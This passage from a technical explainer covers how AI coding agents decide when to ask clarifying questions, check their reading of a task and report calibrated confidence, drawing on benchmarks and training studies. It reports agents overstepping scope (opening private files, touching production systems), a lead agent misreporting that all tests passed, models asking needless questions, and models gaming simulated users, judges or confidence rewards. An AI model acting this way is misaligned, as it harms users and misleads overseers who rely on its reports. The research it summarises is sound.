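An instruction not to interrupt indicates that c is high, but it does not reduce L. A developer who writes "make a reasonable assumption and continue" should therefore also list the actions the agent must not take based on an assumption, such as deleting data or spending money.

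### Gaps the agent hasn't noticed

An agent that has thought of only one reading will put p at 100%. It will then estimate the value of asking as r × 0 × (V + L) = 0, no matter how large the loss would be. High stakes make a somewhat overconfident agent more likely to ask, but they have no effect on an agent that is certain.

REVOIR has the same weakness. It assigns weights to possible readings of the request that a language model proposes, and the developer's intended task may not be among them. If infinite scroll is the only reading on the list, none of the simulated users will ask for page links, so asking will look pointless. Some of the tests that these methods do well on don't involve this problem. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, for example, the agent receives a list of 100 animals or 15 diseases that always includes the right answer.

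An agent could allow for this by using its track record. If one in ten similar tasks has gone wrong because of something the agent hadn't considered, it can cap p at 90%, even when it sees no alternative to its reading. It's hard to know what to ask, though. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might bring out the missing fact only one time in ten. For ordinary pagination, that question is worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 150 = 1.5 minutes, which is far less than the time it takes. With 2,000 minutes of data recovery at stake, it's worth about 21 minutes and the agent should ask. "What must I not change?" would probably do better, because it points the user to constraints, which agents seldom ask about.

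This correction still relies on the agent to recognize high stakes. The server-administration agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often on shared or production systems as on isolated ones, so leaving the decision entirely to the agent's own estimates seems unwise.

For the most damaging actions, a fixed rule is safer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but says that clear rules make most sense where errors are severe or individual judgment may not be robust enough. An agent that can't detect gaps in its own understanding meets the second condition. The harness could require approval before any change to a live database. Because the action triggers the check, this works even if the agent has no doubt about its reading of the request.

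Each such rule adds approval prompts, and users will stop reading the prompts if there are too many, so a developer has to keep the list of rules short. The list also covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated. A rule about database changes wouldn't have stopped the AM-Bench agents from opening private files while they arranged a meeting.

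## How can an agent's understanding be checked before it starts work?

A user can ask the agent to restate the task, write a plan, or show examples of what the finished work will do. Software can also have a model do the task several times and compare the results. Each check generally reveals more misunderstandings than the one before it, although only the plan shows what the agent will change along the way. None of these checks requires retraining the model.

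*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested coding agents on requests with vague words such as "organize". GPT-5 Coder asked whether the word meant sorting, and in which direction, while the older CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID without asking. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for users of OpenAI's Codex, reports that 6.7% of first attempts passed when a request contained an ambiguous term, compared with 89% when the request was fully clarified.

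Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks an agent to "organize the orders by customer". The agent takes this to mean one list sorted by customer name, but the developer wants a separate group of orders for each customer.

### Restating the task

The agent writes down what it thinks the task is, and the user confirms or corrects it. This takes the user a few seconds, but a vague description can hide a misunderstanding. Suppose a developer wants orders grouped by customer, and the agent plans to sort them by customer name in one list. If the agent writes "I'll organize the orders by customer", the developer will agree, because the sentence fits both readings. "I'll return one list, sorted by customer name" would expose the mistake.

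A useful restatement therefore replaces the vague words and names the choices the agent has made. Agents seldom do this unprompted. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports that Claude Code wrote after finishing 40 small tasks from Python projects. Claude Code described 70 decisions in these reports, but identified what the request had left open for only 4.3% of them and mentioned an alternative for 7.1%. A plugin that prompted for this information raised the shares to 59.7% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 5, the model that wrote the reports, also graded them.

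Asking an agent to list its assumptions won't produce a complete list either. In the same experiment, a separate reviewer found 116 decisions in the code that the agent's report had left out. The report contained 89 that the reviewer had missed, and only 57 appeared in both.

Some of these decisions haven't come up yet when the agent restates the task. In one demonstration, a developer asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent's change also made the library advertise to websites that it accepted every other format its underlying software could read. If the agent had restated the task at the start, it would have written "add Brotli support", and the developer would have approved it.

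### Approving a plan

To make a plan, the agent first reads the project without changing it, then lists the files it will change and what each change will do. The user edits or approves the plan before work begins. Reading a plan properly takes minutes, and longer for a large task.

A plan can be as vague as a restatement. The developer would approve "Load the orders, organize them by customer, add tests" without noticing the misreading. A plan that specifies "one list, sorted by customer name" would reveal it, if the developer reads that line. Even that plan would probably leave out smaller questions, such as whether "ana@shop.com" and "Ana@shop.com" are the same customer.

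Unlike a restatement or a sample result, a plan shows what the agent will touch, so it can remind the developer of constraints they forgot to mention. For example, if the agent writes "add a customer column to the orders table", the developer may remember to say that database changes need approval. These reminders matter because agents rarely ask about missing constraints.

Coding products now have planning modes for this purpose. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan, unless the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, tell Claude to keep planning, or approve the plan and choose whether to review each edit. Claude can also use its AskUserQuestion tool to ask questions,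 which Anthropic says are especially common in plan mode.

But recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. Anthropic says this mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though Claude still asks them if the prompt explicitly relies on its doing so. The second model looks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request, so it would presumably let Claude sort a list even if Claude had misread the request. A user who wants to be consulted can switch to plan mode or say so in the request.

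OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends Codex's Plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. It also suggests that users ask Codex to interview them about a rough idea, and that they include in every request the goal, the context, the constraints, and what must be true when the work is done. In early 2026, Codex could use its question tool only in Plan mode, according to a change note in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code. Codex's *plan prompt* told the model to keep asking until the specification was "decision complete".

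Developers who build their own software on these agents can switch off questions without realizing it. Anthropic warns that Claude can't ask clarifying questions if a developer restricts it to a list of tools that omits AskUserQuestion. According to the support thread *Cursor python sdk use*, Cursor automatically declines an agent's questions when the agent runs locally through the company's software development kit. The developer who started the thread found the unresolved points in the agent's plan, in a paragraph headed "Pending your confirmation". Someone who skimmed and approved that plan would have accepted the agent's guesses on those points.

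### What do the built-in question tools achieve?

Built-in question tools achieve little in their default settings. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several coding products on HiL-Bench, where each task is missing several pieces of information that only the user can supply. Agents rarely used the question tools, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once coding has begun. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

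| | Default settings | With detailed instructions on asking and an extra question tool |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 7% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 15% |

Agents given all the information at the start solve 80% to 90% of these tasks.

Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions on average when the prompt included a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. The same warning had much less effect on Claude Code, which improved more when Trinh and colleagues told it that an answer implied by the existing code wasn't good enough.

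These instructions look better on HiL-Bench than they would in daily use, because every task there requires the agent to ask several questions. A developer who told an agent to distrust everything the code implies would have to answer many questions already answered in the project files.

This experiment tested questions rather than plan approval. In SWE-chat, developers interrupted the agent unusually often just after it presented a plan, which is some evidence that users act on plans.

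### Approving examples or tests

The agent can propose a small example input and the output its code should produce, and the user says whether the output is right. The agent then saves the approved examples as tests and writes code that passes them. For the shop, the input might be three orders: order 1 from Ben, order 2 from Ana and order 3 from Ben.

| Reading | Output |
|---|---|
| One sorted list (the agent's) | Ana 2, Ben 1, Ben 3 |
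| A group for each customer (the developer's) | Ben: 1, 3. Ana: 2 |

The developer sees the first output and rejects it. They can do this without noticing that "organize" is ambiguous, so an example is more revealing than a restatement. Checking a few examples this small takes a minute or two, but realistic inputs can take much longer.

Researchers introduced this approach to code generation in 2022 as "test-driven user-intent formalization", along with a system called TiCoder. Fang and colleagues describe TiCoder as generating tests, asking the user about them, and using the answers to rank candidate programs. Each answer clarifies what the user wants and shows which programs already do it.

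Agents also ask better questions when they describe concrete outcomes. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) discusses a request to make a service "asynchronous" without breaking the programs that use it. The agent can ask whether a call should return the result itself or a job number for collecting the result later, rather than asking what "asynchronous" means. The same approach should work outside coding. An agent that is about to fill in a table of 200 suppliers could show the user one finished row first.

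An example tests only the cases it contains. Ben's orders above are already in date order, so the output can't show whether the developer wants the newest first. The agent may also choose an example that hides the problem. If the example contains only one order, from Ana, both designs show Ana and her order, and the developer may well approve. Exposing a misreading requires an input on which the readings give different results, and an agent that has thought of only one reading has no reason to look for such an input.

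### Comparing independent solutions

Software can search for inputs that reveal different interpretations of a request. A model writes several programs from the same request in separate sessions, and the harness runs them all on the same data. If three programs return a single list of orders and two return the orders in groups, the agent shows the developer both outputs and asks which is right. The developer doesn't have to do anything unless the programs disagree, but generating and running the extra programs takes more compute.

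This check misses any misreading that all the programs share. If the model has a 90% chance of sorting each time, five independent programs will all sort 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and their agreement will look reassuring. Writing more programs won't help if the model always sorts.

ClarifyGPT (2023) used this comparison to decide when a coding model should ask a question. Its weakness is that programs also disagree because of bugs, even when the request is perfectly clear. Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to separate the two causes by starting from possible questions instead of finished programs:

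1. A model lists many questions about the request, each with two plausible answers, such as "one list" and "a group for each customer".
2. It drops questions that don't affect what the program should do or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each set agree with each other and the two sets give different results.
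5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, and uses each answer to decide whether the others still matter.

A bug in one program is unlikely to make CONTRA ask a question, because the other two programs in its set can outvote it. Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. The results below are averages across four models.

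| | Share of the needed questions it asked | Share of its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt to ask or write code | 19% | 42% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

CONTRA did better on both measures, but it still missed most of the needed questions. A question counts as needed if it was on the benchmark's list, so some of the other questions CONTRA asked may have been reasonable. The check with six programs also discards some needed questions. Without it, GPT-5-mini asked 39% of the needed questions instead of 35%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 36% to 28%.

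Better questions hardly improved the finished code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs passed the tests when the model used CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 62.5% with the simple prompt. The gains with Gemini 3.1 Pro were about as small, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly anyway, and a program can still fail because of a detail the model didn't ask about.

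Some later methods leave the user out. SpecFix, for example, uses differences between programs to rewrite an ambiguous request automatically. The rewrite may make the programs agree, but the shop's agent can't learn from it whether the developer wanted groups.

### Deciding when a check is worthwhile

Running all four checks on every request would waste time, so the agent needs a way to recognize which requests need them. A low confidence score isn't enough, because it can mean either that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question.

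In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent separately rates its confidence that the next action will help and its uncertainty about the request at every step. An uncertainty of 0 means only one reading is correct, 0.5 means at least one detail is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent has to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. For example, an agent could be 95% confident in its sorting code and still rate its uncertainty about the request "organize the orders by customer" at 0.5.

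Matsnev tested this prompt with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked details. The score was F1, which rewards asking about incomplete requests and penalizes needless questions. On household tasks, the two-number prompt scored 73% higher than a prompt that asked for a single confidence score. It also scored 36% higher than a version that let the agent see its earlier confidence scores.

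Those gains are large partly because the alternatives did badly. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67, while the two-number method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. But F1 slightly undervalues agents that ask sparingly. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, but 94% of its questions were needed, and most users would prefer that to an agent that always asks. On shopping tasks, the models' decisions about whether to ask were right 49% of the time on average, about the same as chance.

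The extra instructions may also lower task success. The average fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with both numbers, though a drop this small could be chance. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also separates uncertainty about the user's goal from the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were clear. It uses the result to choose between asking the user, checking the facts and acting.

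Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, calculate how certain an agent is about an action when it acts by filling in a tool's fields, such as the date, room and length of a meeting. A field that the request settles counts as 1, and an open field with k options counts as 1/k. The agent's certainty about the whole action is the product of these values.

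Suppose the user has given the date, but four rooms are free and the meeting could last 30 or 60 minutes. The certainty is 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Asking about the room would raise it to 1/2 and asking about the length only to 1/4, so the agent asks about the room first. The method also penalizes asking about the same field again, and the agent acts once no question would raise the certainty enough.

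Suri and colleagues tested this method on document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel booking and file management. With GPT-4o and ambiguous requests, the method got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.4 questions per task, while the best alternative got 55.7% right and asked 2.6. When the request was complete, the method still asked 1.1 questions per task, but the alternatives asked at least 2.1.

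The calculation treats every open option as equally likely and every field as equally important, so an agent using it would ask which of four similar rooms to book before asking which of two bank accounts to pay from. The method also works only if the tool has a field for whatever is unclear. An instruction such as "Organize the orders by customer" goes to a coding agent as free text, so there is no list of options to count.

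### A separate agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a second agent to look for missing information. This "intent agent" watches the work and decides when to ask the user, while the main agent reads and edits the code. They tested this setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened issues from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Short issue, no questions | 54.8% |
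| Short issue, one agent codes and decides when to ask | 61.2% |
| Short issue, separate intent agent | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% |

Asking questions recovered 94% of the loss with the intent agent, compared with 41% for the single agent. Timing may be one reason. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages.

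The pair also seems to have chosen well when to ask, mostly not asking about issues it could solve without help. It asked nothing on 31% of the issues and solved 77% of those, about the same share as the agent that couldn't ask. On the other 69%, where it did ask, it solved 66%. Judging from the overall figures, the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44% of those.

This selectivity depends on the model. Kimi K2.6 asked questions about 87% of the issues, averaging 8.7 questions each time to Claude's 3.1. Both had the same overall success rate, 69.4%.

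The method did less well when Fang and colleagues ran it on their short programming requests. It asked 24% of the needed questions, only slightly more than the 19% that models asked with a simple prompt. A watching agent may help more in a large project, where the main agent has more to lose track of. The original experiment also used a simulated user that knew everything the short issue had left out.

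### When one agent delegates to another

An agent often hands parts of its task to other agents, and it then takes the user's place in giving instructions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such teams into 14 kinds. In about 7% of the failures, an agent went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking.

A lead agent can also misread a request and pass its misreading on as a complete, unambiguous instruction, which leaves the next agent nothing to ask about. Suppose a lead agent receives "organize the orders by customer" and tells a coding agent to "return one list of orders, sorted by customer name". The coding agent restates this instruction correctly and writes a sensible plan, and five independent programs give the same output. A testing agent then writes tests from the same instruction, and they pass. The lead agent reports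 that it has organized the orders and that every test has passed.

All the checks passed because they compared the work with the lead agent's instruction instead of the developer's request. The ambiguity disappeared at the first handover, before any of the checks ran. Longer chains have more handovers where this can happen. If each of three handovers preserves the developer's intent 95% of the time, all three do so about 86% of the time.

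The lead agent can make such a mistake easier to find by passing on the developer's exact words and marking what it has added. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* proposes keeping the original request with the main alternative readings, the clarification history, and a record of who chose the final reading. A testing agent that works from the original request might then write tests for groups, and the failed tests would reveal the disagreement. But it might make the same mistake as the lead agent, especially if both run on the same model.

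A coding agent's questions may also fail to reach the developer. If the coding agent asks "One list or groups?", the lead agent may guess the answer, and the coding agent will treat that guess as the developer's decision. The lead agent should answer only if the developer's words or the project files settle the question, and otherwise pass it on to the developer.

The developer can check the whole chain at once by asking to see a sample of the coding agent's output before it does the full job. If the sample read "Ana 2, Ben 1, Ben 3", the developer would know that something had gone wrong, whichever agent had misread the request.

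## How can agents be trained to ask at the right time and report honest confidence?

Developers can teach a model to ask useful questions by rewarding each question according to what happens after it, and to give realistic success estimates by scoring each estimate against the result. Both methods work in experiments, but models trained to ask questions also tend to ask more needless ones. Training a model on its own results mostly teaches it how often it succeeds and which tasks are hard for it. It seldom gets better at predicting which attempts at a given task will fail. Most of the experiments used small models on short tasks, and only a few involved coding.

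### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Many agents learn partly by reinforcement. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the actions in the best-rewarded attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that these tests check only the final state of the code.

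Suppose a model is trained on the task "add pagination", the tests expect numbered pages, and nobody is there to answer questions. A model that guesses correctly 40% of the time scores 0.4 points on average, while one that stops to ask scores zero. Guessing would score higher than asking even if it worked only 5% of the time, so training makes guessing more likely. If a simulated user could answer, and the answer raised the success rate to 90%, asking would score higher than guessing, even after a small penalty for the interruption.

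The Qwen Team also removes training tasks with unclear instructions, because the tests for such tasks often reward the wrong thing. Training on the remaining tasks improved scores on two coding benchmarks and left scores on a third benchmark about the same. But a model trained only on clear tasks never sees a request that calls for a question, so removing the unclear ones may make models ask even less often.

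Companies also train models on people's choices between two replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this has the same effect, because a rater who doesn't see how the conversation continues may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question whose benefit comes later. Their experiments test this only indirectly. They took a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to predict raters' preferences, and had it pick the best of several clarifying questions. Training on its picks clearly helped one of three models but made little difference to the other two. This suggests that ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which question to ask, but it doesn't show that raters prefer guesses to questions.

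*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model acting as judge rated a guess as more helpful than a clarifying question. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words and symbols. One reply supplied code that also put everything in lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked how the user wanted the text split. A reward based only on task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question hadn't produced any code yet. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher than the guess.

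### Rewarding what happens after the question

Zhang and colleagues replaced ratings of single replies with ratings based on a simulated later turn. They used short factual questions, some of which had several right answers depending on what the person meant. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a second model plays several users who want different answers, and replies for each of them.
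3. The first model then answers each user. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, and the direct answer's score is the share it satisfies.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose five people ask who won the football championship, and three mean American football and two mean soccer. An answer about American football scores 60%. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers four of the five people correctly, asking scores 80%, so training favors asking. If all five meant the same sport and the model knew the answer, both replies would score 100% and training would favor the direct answer.

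The training taught Llama 2 much more about what to ask than about when to ask. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 21.1 when it answered directly. When it asked for clarification every time, it scored 28.3 after learning from the reward model's picks and 32.8 after learning from simulated later turns. A version that could choose when to ask asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for one that asked just as often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

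In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on the choice between asking and answering. Each training example pairs a good reply with a bad reply that makes the opposite choice. In one example, a user asks for a company's total liabilities without giving a year, and the accounts cover 2018 and 2019. The good reply asks which year, while the bad one gives the 2019 figure.

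The model also writes its own reply to each request. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its reply becomes the new bad example. If it correctly asks, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues. The whole conversation becomes the good example if it ends in an acceptable answer, and the bad one if it doesn't.

After training on only 50 conversations about financial tables, a model using this method scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing correctly between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for a model that just imitated good conversations. The quality of its answers after asking a question rose from 43.5 to 57.2. When Chen and colleagues left out the simulated turns, the score for choosing hardly changed, at 81.4, but answer quality fell to 50.1. The contrast between asking and answering therefore taught the model when to ask, and the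 simulated turns mostly taught it to use the reply.

The advantage was smaller with more data. With 250 conversations, the scores for choosing correctly were 89.6 and 86.9. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the method improved the answers but didn't consistently improve the choice of whether to ask. The method also needs someone to label which requests call for a question, and Chen and colleagues warn that careless labeling can lead a model to ask needlessly.

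CollabLLM uses simulated conversations instead of those labels. After each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score over several such continuations. The score combines task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A question therefore earns a high reward if it leads to a short, engaging conversation in which the task succeeds.

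The gains on coding problems were small in absolute terms. Llama 3.1 8B solved 9.3% of them originally, 11.0% with a prompt that encouraged questions, and 13.0% after training. Wu and colleagues also had 201 participants write a document with the original, prompted or trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. It also cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Training can thus improve a model's choice of questions more than prompting does, although participants still complained that the trained model asked them to repeat things.

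### Teaching a coding agent what to ask

A coding agent should ask for missing facts that would help it and that the user can supply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured both qualities and turned the results into a reward. They first used annotators' notes on 112 very unclear software issues to sort the missing information into six kinds, such as error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 clear issues, hiding different kinds of information each time. A coding agent solved 23.7% of the 700 rewritten issues it attempted, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions.

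They ranked the six kinds of information by training a model to predict success from which kinds each issue contained, then calculating Shapley values. A Shapley value is the change in the prediction from adding one kind of information, averaged over every order in which the kinds could be added.

For example, suppose the predicted success rate is 20% with neither error information nor expected behavior, 34% with only error information, 24% with only expected behavior, and 40% with both. Error information adds 14 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Expected behavior adds 4 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the full gain of 20 points.

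The table shows the resulting weights, scaled to add up to 1. It also shows how often GPT-5 and the trained model, Clariti, asked about each kind of information.

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of Clariti's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
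| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behavior | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The order is only a rough guide because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the values come from one coding agent. The values also come mostly from bug reports, where an error message can point straight to the faulty code. A request for a new feature, such as pagination, may have no error message, and the expected behavior probably matters most there.

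Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people leave out most often isn't what agents need most, but their evidence is inconsistent. Their table shows error information missing from 65% of real issues and expected behavior missing from 33%, while their text gives these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both what agents need most and what people most often leave out.

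To study what users can answer, the researchers compared GPT-5's questions with the full issues. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about specific things a user can see or do. For example, "Share the stack trace" is answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the software's inner workings, which someone reporting a bug may never have seen. As the number of questions grew, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the success rate levelled off.

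The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that don't repeat one another or follow a template that would fit any issue.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
- **Relevance:** the average weight, from the table above, of the information the questions ask for.

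A judge model goes through the scores in this order, and a set of questions that scores too low on any of them gets no reward. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these scores because rewarding actual success would have meant running the coding agent on a whole task for every set of questions.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask questions before a separate coding agent starts work. It learned first from 3,000 examples and then by reinforcement. They tested it on 250 issues from projects it hadn't seen in training:

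| | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 69% |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Clariti, examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 9% |
| Clariti, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 10% |
| Clariti, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 50% |
| Full issue | 41.6% | 0 | 100% |

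Clariti solved about as many issues as GPT-5 (three more) while asking 41% fewer questions. In one issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether a generated file contained explicit spaces or a kind of flexible spacing used by the typesetting software, while Clariti asked for screenshots. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and Clariti didn't ask any questions.

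Users would still find many of Clariti's questions frustrating, since the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of them, the same share as for GPT-5. It is also hard to explain why the answerability reward mattered so much. Without it, the share of answerable questions fell only slightly, to 34%, but nearly all the benefit of asking disappeared. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the coding agent's context, but that seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because GPT-5 asked more unanswerable questions per issue and did well.

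### Asking too much

A model that learns only from incomplete requests may conclude that it should always ask. In Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, the training examples are mathematical and medical questions with details removed, each with a list of what is missing. For example, the question "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" leaves out the patient's age, medical history and ECG results. A judge model gives the following rewards:

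| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives an answer before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about everything on the list | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5% on AskBench, which Zhao and colleagues built in the same way. But the rewards never favor answering straight away. On a separate set of agent instructions, the trained model asked about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but handled only 62.5% of the clear ones without a question, down from 100%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague instructions and 8 clear ones, so the drop would amount to needless questions about three instructions.

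Another version learned to correct false claims in a user's message. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on such messages, in 46% of conversations it kept asking questions after it had dealt with every false claim. It got 54.8% of final answers right, compared with 62.8% for the version trained on missing details, so the extra questions didn't make it more accurate.

CollabLLM was less selective on questions about a text than on coding. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If 10 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, the original model would make about 2 needed requests for clarification and 9 needless ones. The trained model would make about 5 needed requests and 25 needless ones, so about five in six of its requests would still be needless.

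Developers can reduce this problem by also training on complete requests and by rewarding a direct answer when it's good enough. Zhang and colleagues prefer the direct answer in a tie, and Chen and colleagues include training examples where answering is the right choice.

Evaluators also need to penalize both agents that keep asking when they should act and agents that act blindly when they should ask. In a rubric from *The Verification Horizon*, a judge model scores agents from 0 to 4 and gives low scores for both mistakes. The lowest score is for ignoring the user's explicit wishes about how to work together, for example by asking again after the user has written "don't ask, just implement". The Qwen Team uses this rubric to evaluate agents but trains them with other rewards.

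One of those rewards comes from users' replies in real sessions. If a user objects to a piece of work, it becomes a bad example, so "That's not what I meant" counts against a wrong guess. But under the labelling rules, a request for a different method is neutral if the user hadn't specified one. In one example, the user asked for a login feature without saying how it should work, then asked for a different method from the one the agent had picked. Likewise, "Use numbered pages instead" wouldn't count against an agent that had silently chosen infinite scroll. This is fair to the agent, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to ask next time.

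### Questions that suit the simulated user

A model may also learn to ask questions that work on a simulated user but wouldn't work on a person. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, asking clarifying questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that annotators had marked as having only one meaning. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. However, the simulated user had been told the answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies may still have contained hints that a person who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

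Zhang and colleagues used one simulated user for training and another for testing, so that the model couldn't succeed just by adapting to one simulator. This doesn't remove the hints, because both simulators had access to the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' gains are harder to interpret because they used the same judge for training and testing. Their small model originally scored 65.3% on complete medical exam questions. The version trained to correct false claims scored 99.2%, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning to correct users shouldn't teach a model that much medicine. The training questions may have resembled the exam, or the model may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts. Checks with other judges suggested that decisions about final answers were stable across judges, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

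The order of Clariti's four scores is meant to prevent similar tricks. A model can easily ask an answerable question by asking for something the user has already said. If an issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, the model could ask "What exit code does the build return?" and get a perfect reply that adds no information. The non-redundancy score removes such questions first. The diversity score then removes stock questions that a model could ask about any issue, such as a request for version numbers.

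### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

Models seem to keep their new skills on tasks that resemble the training tasks. The AskBench model's accuracy also rose from 32.0% to 53.9% on math problems from another benchmark, each with one missing value. Clariti worked on new projects, but they involved the same kind of software issues. CollabLLM's move from coding to reading was a bigger change, and its questions became less selective. We can't tell from these results whether a model that learned to ask about bugs would ask good questions about a trip or a contract.

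Constraints may be especially hard to teach this way. Most of these rewards depend on whether the model gets the right result, and an agent can usually finish a task without knowing that database changes need approval. Asking about approval would then go unrewarded, or even be penalized for wasting the user's time. Clariti's weights have the same limitation, because they measure how much each kind of information helps the code pass its tests. To teach agents to ask about constraints, developers would have to include compliance in the reward, much as AM-Bench includes it in its scores.

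### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for finishing tasks doesn't depend on the agent's success estimate, so it does nothing to correct the overconfidence that untrained agents usually show. A Brier reward does. If the agent gives a probability c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

Let p be the true chance of success. The average reward is then

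p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent's estimate affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. The agent therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the true probability. If p is 40%, the average reward is 0.76 for an honest estimate and 0.60 for an estimate of 80%.

Some other sensible-looking rewards encourage dishonest estimates. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, which subtracts the size of the error. With p at 40%, an honest estimate would earn 0.52 on average, but an estimate of 0% would earn 0.60, so the agent would learn to say that it was certain to fail.

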